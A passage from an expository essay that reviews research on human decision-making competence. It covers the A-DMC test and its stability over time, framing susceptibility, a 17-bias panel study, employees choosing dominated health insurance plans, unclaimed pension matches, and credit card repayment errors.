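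Each participant both takes the test and reports their own outcomes. Parker and colleagues reply that the A-DMC measures performance, so people can't raise their score by describing themselves favourably. This addresses boasting, but someone who carelessly answers at random will still do badly on the test and report a surprising number of rare misfortunes.

By a rough calculation, careless answers might explain some of the smaller gaps between low and high scorers, but not the largest ones. Suppose that 8% of the lower-scoring half answered yes or no at random, nobody in the other half did, and the two halves were otherwise alike. The share of low scorers who had thrown out spoiled food would then be 88% instead of 91%, which matches the data. The share reporting more than five speeding tickets would rise from 1.2% to about 5%, over half of the way to the actual 8.1%. But the share who had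 been evicted would rise only from 3.4% to about 7%, far below the actual 23.6%.

### From age 19 to age 30

The adult test was adapted from a version for teenagers. In 2005, Parker and Fischhoff published results for 110 young men who had taken the teenage version at about 19. The men belonged to a long-running study of drug abuse that had recruited both children whose fathers had a substance use disorder and children whose fathers did not. Men with higher scores had less history of delinquency, cannabis use and early sex, and some of these links remained after controlling for vocabulary and for tests of planning and self-control.

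By 2018, another 416 people in the same project had taken the youth test, and 146 people had taken both the youth test at 19 and the adult test at 30. The correlation between their two overall scores was 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. That is impressive given that the two tests were not identical. Nitsch and colleagues found about the same agreement between CCEI scores measured only five months apart.

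The individual tasks were much less stable:

| Task | What it mainly tests | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Consistency | 0.17 |
| Risk | Consistency | 0.07 |
| Confidence | Accuracy | −0.03 |
| Social norms | Accuracy | 0.29 |
| Choosing by a rule | Skill | 0.55 |
| Sunk costs | Ignoring past spending | 0.18 |

Scores were by far the most stable on the task in which people can't be inconsistent. This is partly because the youth test had only five framing pairs and five risk comparisons, so both scores were very noisy. The usual correction for noise raises the correlation over time to roughly 0.4 for framing, but only to about 0.1 for risk. People may therefore have lasting differences in how much wording affects them, but there is little evidence of lasting differences in how consistent their probability judgments are.

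Mothers in the project also described their children's behaviour when the children were 14. In the combined sample, youth test scores had a correlation of −0.33 with mother-reported delinquency, which is good evidence that the link between low scores and bad behaviour doesn't depend on self-reports. But controlling for cognitive ability reduced the correlation to −0.14. The delinquency also came about five years before the test, and childhood circumstances could have influenced both the delinquency and the scores. Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood at the start of the study, at ages 9 to 13, correlated more strongly with test scores (−0.42) than any of the behaviours did.

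Only two of the outcomes came after the test at 19. People with higher scores used slightly less cannabis at 22 (−0.15) and drank slightly more often (0.10). The cannabis link fell to −0.07 and was no longer significant after controlling for cognitive ability. Parker and colleagues add that such behaviour isn't necessarily irrational, since it may fit a person's own beliefs and values. The 2020 review also cites a study by Weller and colleagues in which decision-making competence at age 10 or 11 predicted problems with other people two years later.

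Official records would be better evidence than people's memories, and Parker and colleagues called for independent checks of this kind in 2015. As of late 2026, no one seems to have linked A-DMC scores to credit files, court records or medical records. Yet *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a review of research on older people, lists the A-DMC among the most common performance-based measures. Surveys can be linked to financial records, since *How well do survey self reports align with administrative data* compares people's answers about their borrowing with their credit bureau files.

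Medical records would raise a further problem, because failing health can lower a person's score. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) argue that decisions get worse as cognition declines, even in people without dementia. To show that poor decisions damage health, researchers would need scores from well before people became ill.

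## Susceptibility to framing and other single biases

The framing task is the A-DMC's most direct test of inconsistent preferences, because people judge the same options twice and only the wording changes. If low scorers on the A-DMC have worse life outcomes because their preferences are inconsistent, people who are easily swayed by wording should have worse outcomes than others.

### Scoring a person's susceptibility

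Half of the task's 14 pairs involve risk. *Decision-Making Competence in Older Adults* (Del Missier, Hansson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals. The gain version offers a choice between saving 600 animals for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. In the loss version, the sure option loses 600 animals, and the gamble has a 75% chance of losing 400 and a 25% chance of losing all 1,200. Both versions describe the same options, but people tend to prefer the sure option in gain versions and the gamble in loss versions. In the other seven pairs, people rate a single thing, such as ground beef described as "80% lean" in one version and "20% fat" in the other.

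People answer on a scale from 1 to 6. The two versions come in separate sets with other tasks in between, so that people don't repeat their first answer. Researchers average the gap between the two answers, ignoring its direction, and reverse the result so that 5 means no gap.

Because the score ignores direction, it can't separate framing from random error. Someone who always rates "lean" beef one point higher gets the same score as someone whose answers vary randomly by one point in either direction. The average gap in Del Missier and colleagues' first test was about 1.07 points, which random variation alone would produce if each answer had a standard deviation of 0.95 points (2 × 0.95/√π ≈ 1.07). Someone who ticks 3 every time gets a perfect score because their answers never differ.

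A single pair can show that wording sways a group, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which people are easily swayed. The full 14-pair task had a reliability of 0.57 in the first test and 0.65 in the second. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of one pair is then 0.57/(14 − 13 × 0.57), or about 0.09, and 0.12 with the higher figure. Even if susceptibility to framing perfectly predicted some life outcome, one pair would correlate with that outcome at only about 0.3 (√0.09).

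The pesticide problem also shows why a low score need not be harmful. Both options save 600 animals on average, so a person who switches between them loses nothing in expectation. Framing harms people only when it leads them to choose an option that is worse for them.

### Framing scores and life outcomes

There is little direct evidence on how the framing task alone relates to life outcomes. The separate A-DMC tasks broadly follow the pattern of the whole battery, but framing scores would probably predict bad outcomes even if susceptibility to framing never hurt anyone, because they have a correlation of about 0.4 (√0.16) with the factor common to the tasks. If the tasks predict outcomes only through that factor, framing scores should still have a correlation of at least about 0.12 with avoiding bad outcomes (0.4 times the whole battery's correlation of 0.29). That would be statistically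 significant in a sample of 360.

To do lasting harm, a bias must also persist. Del Missier and colleagues gave three of the A-DMC tasks to 278 Swedes twice, five years apart. The participants were aged 60 to 85 at the second test, and the researchers had screened out people with dementia. The average framing score fell from 3.93 to 3.83, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the decline was concentrated among people aged 80 or over. Scores on the other two tasks didn't fall, though practice from the first test may have hidden some decline.

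Individual framing scores changed much more than the average did. The last column shows each correlation divided by the square root of the product of the task's two reliabilities, the usual correction for noise.

| Task | Correlation over five years | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Choosing by a rule | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Sunk costs | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The sunk cost task was even less reliable than the framing task, yet its scores look almost perfectly stable after correction. Noise is therefore not the main reason that framing scores changed. The corrected figure for framing, 0.36, is close to the rough estimate of 0.4 for people tested at 19 and again at 30.

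The evidence on framing only weakly supports Del Missier and colleagues' suggestion that people may build up a "decision-making reserve" that protects their decisions as other abilities decline. People's framing scores at the first test predicted their later framing scores (0.22) slightly less well than their vocabulary at the first test (0.26) or their years of education (0.28) did. The researchers didn't measure life outcomes, but if susceptibility to framing changes this much in five years, it is unlikely to cost the same people money for decades.

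### Is it a mistake to respond to wording?

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that responding to a frame can be reasonable, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When asked for the "half-empty" cup, they were more likely to pick the one that had been full than when asked for the "half-full" cup. A listener who hears "half-empty" can reasonably guess that the cup used to be fuller.

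The same can apply to beef. Suppose a shopper doesn't know how much fat is normal, and half of all beef is leaner than usual. If butchers with leaner beef advertise the lean percentage rather than the fat percentage 80% of the time, and butchers with fattier beef do so 40% of the time, a "lean" label means a two-in-three chance that the beef is leaner than usual (0.4/0.6). A "fat" label means a one-in-four chance (0.1/0.4). The labels "80% lean" and "20% fat" are logically equivalent, but a sensible shopper should prefer the first. On this view, the shopper's two ratings don't contradict each other, because each label gave the shopper different information.

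One reply is that the wording in the test reveals nothing about the beef, because the same researchers wrote both versions, so anyone who noticed the repetition should give the same rating twice. But the test is designed to keep people from noticing. They may be drawing information from the wording out of habit, which works well in shops but not on this questionnaire.

In the Swedish data, people with larger vocabularies were less affected by framing, with a correlation of 0.30 between vocabulary and resistance to framing at the second test. This is a better reply to the idea that responding to frames is mainly skilled listening, since in that case people with larger vocabularies should respond more. It is not decisive, because people with better verbal skills may also make fewer random errors or remember the earlier version.

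The leakage argument is also weaker for the pesticide problem, which states every outcome and its probability. The best defence of people's choices in it is that they may read "saving 600" as "saving at least 600" and "losing 600" as "losing at least 600", which would make the sure option better in the gain version. In either case, a reasonable habit can still cost money, because once butchers know that shoppers trust the word "lean", those with fatty beef have a reason to use it too.

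### Seventeen biases in one American panel

Someone who resists framing may still depart from standard theory in other ways. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, tested the same people for 17 biases, although none of the tests compared gain and loss wordings. They used the American Life Panel, a nationally representative online panel. In the winter of 2014–15, 1,427 people completed the tests, and 845 of them did so again about three years later. Almost all the choices involved imaginary money.

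The last column of the table separates inconsistent or dominated choices from preferences that are merely unusual and from errors of other kinds.

| Bias | What counts as showing it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GARP violations | Contradictory choices on 11 budgets like the Dutch ones | Inconsistency |
| GARP and dominance violations | Contradictions in the same choices once their mirror images are added | Inconsistency |
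| Narrow bracketing | Two choices that are worse together than another available pair | Inconsistency |
| Preference for certainty | Valuing a sure payment more than expected utility theory allows | Unusual preference |
| Loss aversion | Refusing a coin flip to win $80 or lose $50, or six such flips | Unusual preference |
| Ambiguity aversion | Preferring a bag with 45 winning balls in 100 to one with an unknown mix | Unusual preference |
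| Present bias, money | Being less patient when the earlier payment is today than when it is five weeks away | Borderline |
| Present bias, food | Choosing the tastier snack for today but the healthier one for five weeks' time | Borderline |
| Overconfidence in level | Overestimating one's score on a three-question quiz | Wrong belief |
| Overconfidence in precision | Being 100% certain of one's quiz score or future income | Wrong belief |
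| Overconfidence in rank | Ranking one's intelligence higher than a test does | Wrong belief |
| Disbelief in the law of large numbers | Underestimating the 78% chance of 481 to 519 heads in 1,000 coin flips | Wrong belief |
| Gambler's fallacy | Thinking that heads is less likely after a run of heads | Wrong belief |
| Loan costs | Underestimating the interest rate implied by a loan's terms | Wrong belief |
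| Savings growth | Underestimating what savings will grow to | Wrong belief |
| Limited attention | Regretting not having paid more attention to one's finances | Lapse |
| Limited memory | Promising to do a $10 survey the next day, then not doing it | Lapse |

Present bias is a borderline case of inconsistency because someone with one stable ranking of the options can choose a tasty snack for today and a healthy one for five weeks from now. The choices contradict each other only if the person changes the plan when the day arrives.

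One test of narrow bracketing, which means making each decision in isolation, gave people two choices. The first was between gaining $850 for sure and an even chance of gaining $100 or $1,600. The second was between losing $650 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,550 or gaining $100. Taking the sure gain and the risky loss gives an even chance of losing $700 or gaining $950. Taking the risky gain and the sure loss is clearly better, because it gives an even chance of losing $550 or gaining $950. Yet 23% chose the worse pair, although the instructions told them to consider both decisions together. Stango and Zinman count 59% as bracketing narrowly because they also include people who took more risk than a risk-averse person would, some of whom may just like gambling.

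The typical person showed 10 of the 17 biases. About 53% violated GARP at least once, and 96% did so under the stricter test with mirror images.

### How the biases go together

To correct for noise, Stango and Zinman used each person's answers in one round as a check on their answers in the other. A slip in 2014 shouldn't recur in 2017, so whatever repeats across rounds should reflect lasting differences between people.

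After this correction, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13. It was 0.25 between biases of a similar type, compared with 0.58 between different tests of cognitive skill. There is therefore no strong general tendency to be biased. Even the two forms of inconsistency, narrow bracketing and GARP violations, were only modestly correlated (0.31). GARP violations were more strongly correlated with the gambler's fallacy (0.41) and with reasoning ability (−0.46). These estimates are imprecise, and a few of the corrected correlations were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

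### Counting biases and measuring finances

*We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman 2019), an earlier paper on the same panel, counted how many biases each person showed and compared the count with their finances. Its objective measure of finances was the share of five good signs a person had: positive net worth, retirement savings, stocks, recent saving and no recent severe hardship. The regressions controlled for four tests of cognitive skill, income, education, personality, patience and risk aversion.

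People whose count of biases was one standard deviation higher scored 22 to 30% lower on this measure, depending on which biases were counted. The 22% difference is about 0.6 fewer good signs out of five. On a measure of how people felt about their finances, the difference was 26 to 43%.

These are large differences, but they depend heavily on the correction for noise. For feelings about finances, each extra bias was associated with a drop of 0.084 on a 0-to-1 scale after the correction and only 0.019 before it. The ratio implies that, with the other characteristics held constant, less than a quarter of the remaining variation in the count repeats from one round to the next. The correction assumes that all of this repeated variation reflects bias, so it also magnifies any part that comes from a lasting habit of answering surveys carelessly. Stango and Zinman control for response times and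 skipped questions, which should catch some careless answering but probably not all.

Financial condition may also affect the count, which would explain some of the link. A version of the count with only limited attention and limited memory predicted financial condition at least as well as the full count. But the attention question is whether people regret paying so little attention to their finances, and people in financial trouble have more reason to regret that.

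### Do the inconsistencies carry the link?

Stango and Zinman's 2019 paper gives some reason to doubt it. They split the count in two. The link with finances was robust for wrong beliefs, lapses and narrow bracketing, but less robust for the group that contained both GARP measures. That group also included loss aversion, ambiguity aversion, preference for certainty and present bias, so the split doesn't isolate inconsistency.

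In their 2020 paper, Stango and Zinman used factor analysis to reduce the 17 biases and 12 other traits, including cognitive skills, to eight common factors. One factor consisted mainly of the three inconsistencies and limited memory. With the other factors held constant, people one standard deviation higher on it scored 0.029 lower on the objective financial measure, about 5% of the average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.060 lower to 0.002 higher. The factor had no clear link with feelings about finances, life satisfaction, happiness or health. By contrast, a factor combining low cognitive skills, overconfidence and mistakes about numbers was associated with a score 0.110 lower on the objective measure.

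This is a weak test of inconsistency. With only 11 budgets, almost half of the participants had no GARP violations, and two of the three inconsistency measures came from the same 11 choices. The test could easily have missed a modest effect on finances.

The published version of the study, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It reduced the biases and standard preferences to four factors, one of which, decision quality, was strongly related to people's outcomes in the expected direction. This time the factor analysis left out cognitive skills. Decision quality was strongly related to those skills, so it could predict outcomes partly because it reflects them. In this panel, the inconsistencies were clearly linked to outcomes when the factors left out cognitive skills, but at most weakly linked when the analysis separated inconsistencies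 from cognitive skills.

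## Employees who chose dominated health plans

Stango and Zinman could only correlate inconsistent answers with people's finances. Researchers can directly calculate losses from health insurance choices, because some American employers offer plans that cost employees more than an otherwise identical plan, no matter how much medical care the employee needs.

*Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) examines the best-known case, a Fortune 100 company, and covers 23,894 employees who bought insurance only for themselves. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2017 as *Choose to Lose*.

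These employees paid a premium out of their wages whether or not they fell ill. They also paid their own medical bills up to a yearly amount called the deductible, then a percentage of any further bills until they reached a cap.

In 2010 the company replaced its three plans with a menu from which employees built their own. They chose one of four deductibles ($350, $500, $750 or $1,000), one of three caps, one of two percentages and one of two sets of fees for doctor's visits, for 48 possible plans. All 48 came from the same insurer and were otherwise identical, so cost was the only reason to prefer one to another.

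Of these plans, 36 had a deductible below $1,000. For 35 of them, the extra premium was more than the lower deductible could ever save. The remaining plan was within $20 of being dominated.

### One pair of plans

Plan 13 had a $500 deductible and Plan 37 had a $1,000 deductible. They were otherwise the same, but Plan 13 cost $638 more a year. The figures in the table are for an employee who pays 20% of bills above the deductible, up to a further $2,500 (both were options on the menu). They exclude fees for doctor's visits.

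| Medical bills in the year | Employee pays with $500 deductible | Employee pays with $1,000 deductible | Saved by the lower deductible | Net loss after $638 extra premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $638 |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $638 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | $400 | $238 |
| $5,000 | $1,400 | $1,800 | $400 | $238 |
| $13,500 or more | $3,000 | $3,500 | $500 | $138 |

The lower deductible saves at most $500, the difference between the two deductibles, so Plan 13 always costs at least $138 more than Plan 37. A different percentage or cap would change some of the rows but not this limit. Plan 37 is cheaper even in years with high medical bills, so fear of such a year is no reason to choose Plan 13.

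Taxes make the comparison closer, because employees pay premiums from untaxed income but often pay medical bills from taxed income. At a tax rate of 19%, the average that Bhargava and colleagues estimated, the extra premium effectively costs $517 (0.81 × $638), still just over $500. For someone taxed at 25% it costs $479, so Plan 13 would save about $20 in a year of very high medical bills. At the average rate, 30 of the 36 plans remained dominated.

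### Who chose them and what they lost

Before any tax adjustment, 61% of employees chose a dominated plan, and 55% did after adjusting for each employee's estimated tax rate. Inattention to the enrolment deadline can't explain this, because the company put existing employees who made no choice into the cheapest plan, which was not dominated.

Bhargava and colleagues had each employee's medical bills, so they could calculate what the same care would have cost under other plans. Employees with a deductible below $1,000 would have saved an average of $353 a year after tax by choosing the same plan with the $1,000 deductible. Those who picked the $350 deductible would have saved $590. The excess spending was 24% of the premiums for the chosen plans in the published version, and 42% of a typical employee's premium in the working paper. The 42% looks too high, since $353 is only about 29% of the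 average premium in that paper ($1,205).

Lower-paid employees were 24 to 30 percentage points more likely than the best-paid employees to choose a dominated plan, with other characteristics held constant. Those earning under $20,000 could have saved an average of over 4% of their salary by choosing the plan with the lowest average cost across the workforce. Women, older employees and people with chronic illnesses were also more likely to choose dominated plans.

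If the company had offered no choice and put every employee in the lowest-cost plan, 84% would have done at least as well as they did with their own choice, and the average saving would have been $320. Only 1% of employees had picked this plan themselves.

Employees could choose again the following year, when premiums rose by an average of 31% and all 36 lower-deductible plans became dominated before tax. Only a modest share switched, and low-paid employees were less likely to do so. The largest group of switchers moved to a financially better plan.

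### Why did they choose them?

The 48 plans were hard to search, partly because the company's website had employees pick one feature at a time and showed the price only after they had built a whole plan. To test whether this difficulty explained their choices, Bhargava and colleagues ran online experiments in which thousands of people made hypothetical choices from much simpler menus. These choices peaked at the $500 and $1,000 deductibles, as the real ones did, even though hypothetical choices can be careless.

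Simplifying the menu helped only a little. Even with four plans that differed only in deductible and price, most people failed to spot the dominated ones. Telling people how much was at stake hardly improved their choices either. This suggests they didn't fail merely because they thought it wasn't worth looking, although most didn't expect a menu to contain such poor plans.

Participants' understanding of insurance mattered more. Most didn't properly understand terms such as "deductible", and those who understood less made worse choices. Decision aids that taught people how the costs worked significantly improved their choices, although nearly 30% still picked a dominated plan with the strongest aid.

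This result is also evidence against the idea that people simply prefer low deductibles. If they already knew what a low deductible cost and wanted one anyway, explaining the costs shouldn't have changed their minds. Some of the people who didn't change their minds may still have had this informed preference.

In a final experiment, the researchers varied the prices and asked people about their health. Prices had a modest effect on choices, while people's view of their own health had a strong effect. Those who felt less healthy chose more coverage even when it was so expensive that the plan was dominated. They seem to have reasoned that sick people need generous insurance, without working out whether the generous plan would save them money.

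Brooks and Hamman (2018) also found that real employees who knew more about insurance made better choices. Only 10% of employees answered every insurance question correctly, and 65% of this group took the high-deductible plan. About a third of employees used a new decision aid, but 78% of those users still enrolled in a dominated plan.

### Paying more to avoid a large bill

Employees who chose the $500 deductible paid about $625 extra in premiums to avoid additional medical costs of $230 on average and $500 at most. A person with no savings might sensibly prefer a slightly higher premium every month to a sudden bill, but these employees paid more in extra premiums than the lower deductible could have saved them.

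If an employee with the $1,000 deductible has large medical bills in the first week of the year and has to borrow the full $500, they can repay it with the $52 a month they save on premiums. Ignoring taxes, this would clear the debt within a year at any annual interest rate up to about 43%, so even borrowing on an expensive credit card would cost less than choosing the lower deductible. The lower deductible might be cheaper for someone who could borrow only at the 3,450% that the Icelandic payday lender charged.

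Taxes weaken this argument. At a 19% tax rate, saving $625 in premiums adds only $506 to an employee's take-home pay, which leaves almost nothing for interest if the full $500 comes due. Employees could avoid this problem by paying their bills through a flexible spending account, which also uses untaxed money. The defence is therefore reasonable for someone who expects high bills, has no savings and can't borrow cheaply. It is much weaker for a healthy employee, who pays the extra $506 every year and may never reach the deductible.

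The plan with a $750 deductible typically cost over $500 more in premiums than the one with a $1,000 deductible, but the lower deductible could save an employee at most $250. An employee worried about having enough cash would have done better to choose the $1,000 deductible and set aside the premium savings.

Bhargava and colleagues also consider whether people who skip needed care when they have to pay for it themselves might buy a low deductible to make sure they see a doctor. This would be an expensive way to encourage only a little more care, because a $500 and a $1,000 deductible give different incentives mainly when yearly bills fall between those amounts.

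### Explaining the costs to Wisconsin employees

*Report on Health Plan Choice Study* (Sydnor and Park, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested these explanations on real decisions. The trial recruited 2,718 employees of the Universities of Wisconsin during the autumn 2023 enrolment period. Most state employees could choose between a traditional plan and a high-deductible plan with a health savings account, which holds untaxed money for medical costs.

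For a family, the high-deductible plan saved $2,148 a year in premiums, and the state paid another $1,500 into the account, for a total of about $3,650. In the worst case, the family's medical costs would be about $3,000 higher than under the traditional plan, so the family would still save about $650.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw only the standard information, the second also watched a short video about the trade-offs, and the third saw the video and graphs of likely costs for people with similar health risks.

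| | Standard information | Video | Video and graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the high-deductible plan would probably cost them less | 41% | 50% | 63% |
| Thought its worst case was cheaper | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| Intended to choose it | 41% | 42% | 47% |
| Actually enrolled in it | 41% | 43% | 43% |

The graphs changed many people's beliefs but hardly affected their enrolment. The 2-point difference in enrolment was not statistically significant, but with about 900 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true effect of 5 points. The participants were also unusual, since 36% already had the high-deductible plan, compared with 19% of everyone the state's programme covered.

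Poor understanding is therefore only part of the explanation. Even with the graphs, most people didn't realise that the high-deductible plan was cheaper in the worst case. But many of those who learned that it would probably save them money evidently kept the plan they had. Some wrote that they didn't want to manage a savings account. Others preferred the traditional plan because it was "what I am used to and know the most about".

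The trial also tests the liquidity defence. About 18% of participants doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency. With only the standard information, 32% of them intended to choose the high-deductible plan, compared with 43% of the others. Their caution makes some sense, because premium savings arrive month by month while a large bill can come in January. But most people who could find $2,000 also intended to avoid the high-deductible plan, even though it was cheaper, and a shortage of cash can't be their reason.

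The decision aids seemed to make people with little cash even less keen on the high deductible, perhaps by drawing attention to the bills they might face. But each group had only about 160 such people, so this could be chance.

### Staying in a plan that has become worse

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, had already found strong inertia at another large firm. He used a major change in the firm's insurance to separate employees' preference for a plan from their tendency to stay in it. Some employees ended up in dominated plans because they did not switch when prices changed.

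A plan that was once a sensible choice can become expensive for employees who stay in it out of inertia. Inertia can't explain the first-year results in Bhargava and colleagues' study, because the company had just replaced its whole menu of plans and almost everyone made an active choice. It fits the second-year and Wisconsin results much better. In Wisconsin, 23% of participants in the traditional plan had ever carefully considered the alternative, compared with 49% of those in the high-deductible plan. Yet those in the traditional plan were slightly more likely to feel very confident that they had the best plan (52% against 48%).

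Handel also estimated that if employees became less inert, their individual choices would improve but adverse selection would get substantially worse. Adverse selection means that people who expect high medical costs choose more generous insurance, which raises its price. A change that helps one employee can therefore raise premiums for colleagues who stay in the generous plan.

### How common are such menus?

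One company with 48 strangely priced plans may be unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, looked for dominated plans in a national survey of employers. Their main sample is 331 firms that offered one high-deductible and one lower-deductible plan in 2015.

At 37% of these firms, the high-deductible plan was cheaper at every level of medical spending. At many others, it cost more only over some middle range of spending. At 53% of the firms, including the 37%, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the high-deductible plan. In the 2020 version of their paper, Liu and Sydnor estimate that an employee with typical medical risks would save an average of $569 a year by choosing it, averaged across all the firms. The average saving was $1,121 at firms where it was cheaper at every level of spending.

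Employees did respond to these differences. High-deductible plans averaged 47% of enrolment at firms where they were always cheaper, compared with 25% at firms where the choice involved an ordinary trade-off. But even where these plans were always cheaper, slightly more than half of employees were in other plans.

The survey doesn't show which doctors and hospitals each plan covered, so Liu and Sydnor had to assume that the high-deductible plan's network was at least as good. Provider networks are the top consideration when privately insured Americans choose a plan, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute's survey brief *Provider Networks and Out-of-Pocket Costs Drive Health Plan Choice* (2026). Earlier studies of single firms often found that the plans had similar networks, but some employees in the national sample may have paid more to get a better network.

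The hassle of managing a savings account could matter even more. If it is as bad as losing $78 a year, the share of firms where the high-deductible plan is always better falls from 37% to 31%. If it is as bad as losing $1,110, the share falls to 4%. Both dollar estimates come from an earlier study of how people perceive these plans. The higher one seems too large for the paperwork alone and may partly reflect confusion about how the accounts work. Confusion would help explain why employees chose the worse plan, but they would still have lost money by choosing it.

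Employers probably don't intend most of these menus as traps. Healthier people tend to choose high deductibles, so those plans have lower average costs, and firms pass the savings on through lower premiums. At firms where the two deductibles differed by about $1,000, a typical employee would pay $407 more in medical bills with the higher deductible, but the total premium was $952 lower. Some firms also deliberately favour the high-deductible plan, which Liu and Sydnor calculate could account for up to 45% of the cases in which that plan was always cheaper.

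If everyone moved to the high-deductible plan, its average costs would rise and firms would probably make it less generous. Any one employee could therefore save by switching, but employees couldn't all get these savings at once. Part of what people in dominated plans overpay helps make the high-deductible plan cheap for their colleagues.

People can also choose badly when no plan is dominated. The Conversation's *Choosing health insurance is so complicated* reports that at a large Midwestern university offering only two plans, identical except in cost, almost a quarter of about 2,300 employees picked the one that left them financially worse off. Such mistakes may extend beyond insurance, since *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) connects choosing dominated health plans with forgoing employer pension contributions.

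### Dominated but consistent

An employee can choose a dominated plan every year without ever being inconsistent. Suppose someone always takes the lowest deductible on the menu and compares premiums only between plans with the same deductible. This rule ranks all 48 plans in a stable order. The employee would choose a $350 deductible both before and after the 31% price rise, and no trader could lead them through a cycle of plans. They would still overpay by hundreds of dollars a year. They resemble the experimental subject who puts everything into the more expensive account and gets a perfect CCEI.

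We can see a contradiction only by comparing someone's choice of plan with what they want in other situations. Taking Plan 13 instead of Plan 37 amounts to accepting a bet that loses between $138 and $638. Someone who takes Plan 13 but would refuse that bet is swayed by framing. Enrolment records show which plan a person took, but not whether they would refuse the bet.

Even then, the person may have a false belief about the costs. In the Wisconsin trial, 32% of those who saw only the standard information expected to lose at least $500 by taking the high-deductible plan. Given that belief, the traditional plan was a sensible choice. If they later learn the true costs and switch, they haven't contradicted themselves.

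Inertia, the tendency to stay in one's current plan, comes closer to inconsistency. Two employees with the same health, income and tastes can choose different plans from the same menu only because one joined the firm before prices changed and kept the old plan. No single ranking of the plans explains both choices, but a ranking that also counts the effort of switching can.

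## Unclaimed pension matches and expensive debt

Many American employers add money to an employee's pension account when the employee contributes. A typical match might be 50 cents for each dollar contributed, up to 6% of pay. Employees who contribute less than this limit turn down part of their pay, but this may be reasonable if they need the money now, because people who withdraw it early usually pay a tax penalty.

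Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, studied workers who had neither reason. (This Choi is not the first author of the Dutch experiment.) The workers were over 59½, so they could withdraw money for any purpose without penalty. They were also vested, meaning they would keep the match even if they left the firm.

Such a worker can collect the match without saving anything. Suppose someone earns $40,000, pays 20% income tax and has the match described above. If they contribute $2,400, their take-home pay falls by $1,920, because contributions are untaxed. The employer adds $1,200. They can then withdraw the $3,600, which leaves $2,880 after tax, so they are $960 better off and their pension account is no smaller than before. Even someone who is impatient, short of cash or afraid of the stock market would gain from this, so contributing less than the threshold is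 a dominated choice, apart from the paperwork.

Yet at the average firm, 36% of eligible workers over 59½ contributed too little to get the full match. They lost an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507. Averaged over all eligible older workers, the loss is about $180 a year. Some people must lose far more than the average. With the match in the example, a worker who earns $80,000 and contributes nothing loses $2,400 a year before tax.

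Choi, Laibson and Madrian also used a survey to explain to employees what they were giving up. Those who completed it raised their contributions by 0.67% of income, which was not statistically significant. If the match is 50 cents per dollar, an employee who misses out on matching money worth 1.6% of pay is contributing 3.2% of pay too little, so an increase of 0.67% would close only about a fifth of the gap.

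### Why leave the match unclaimed?

Paperwork is a poor explanation for unclaimed matches. If it took five hours a year, a worker would have to value their time at over $100 an hour for $507 not to be worth collecting. Bhargava and Conell Price (2020) tested this explanation directly in *Serenity Now*. Few of the employees they studied thought enrolling would be much trouble, and simplifying the process didn't increase saving.

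Telling employees about the match didn't increase their contributions either, but offering them a $10 Amazon gift card led a significant share to contribute more. This is odd, because the match was worth much more than $10. The response to the gift card also counts against distrust as a general explanation, since someone who expects to lose whatever they put into a pension has little reason to put in more for a gift card. Distrust could still explain why other employees didn't respond.

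Procrastination is a better explanation. Suppose that doing the paperwork feels as bad as losing $50, and that a person gives anything after today only 90% of the weight they give to today. The $507 they lose each year is about $1.40 a day. Doing the paperwork today feels like losing $50, while doing it tomorrow feels like losing only about $46 (90% of $51.40), so they wait. The next day they make the same comparison and wait again. After a year, they have lost $507 to avoid a $50 chore. A $10 gift card available only today would get them to act by reducing the $50 to $40, while a reminder of the match would change nothing.

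This is a simple version of the standard model of present bias. Bhargava and Conell Price calculate that the standard model can't explain what the employees they studied did and believed, and propose one based on financial anxiety and "delayed optimism" instead. So the gift card result suggests people care too much about the present, but doesn't establish exactly how.

### Paying off the cheaper card

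Credit card debt allows a cleaner test, because the people who make the mistake are already doing the paperwork. *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) uses records from five British card companies covering 1.4 million people in 2013 and 2014. Its main sample is people who owed money on two cards and paid more than the minimum on at least one.

On average, the more expensive card charged 22.9% interest a year and the cheaper one 16.6%. A person pays the least interest by making the minimum payment on both cards and putting everything else on the more expensive one until it is paid off. Each £100 that goes to the cheaper card instead adds about £6.30 a year in interest. The total repayment is the same either way, so the best split doesn't depend on how patient the person is or how they feel about risk.

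After making the minimum payments, British cardholders should have put 97% of the rest of their repayments on the card with the higher interest rate. They put 51.5% on it, about what they would have put there if they had ignored interest rates. Mexican cardholders make almost the same mistake.

The table shows how much interest people could have saved in a year by moving as much of their debt to their cheapest cards as their credit limits allowed.

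| Cards with debt | Average saving | A quarter could save more than | A tenth could save more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | £65 | £70 | £167 |
| Three | £121 | £133 | £414 |
| Four | £198 | £263 | £704 |
| Five | £248 | £367 | £927 |

Most people with two cards therefore lost little. In the median month, a person put £17.80 on the wrong card, which costs about £1.10 a year at the average difference in rates. The American Economic Association, in its summary of the study, puts the loss for some borrowers as high as £1,000 a year. But such cases are rare, since people with five cards account for only about 2.5% of the monthly records in the four samples.

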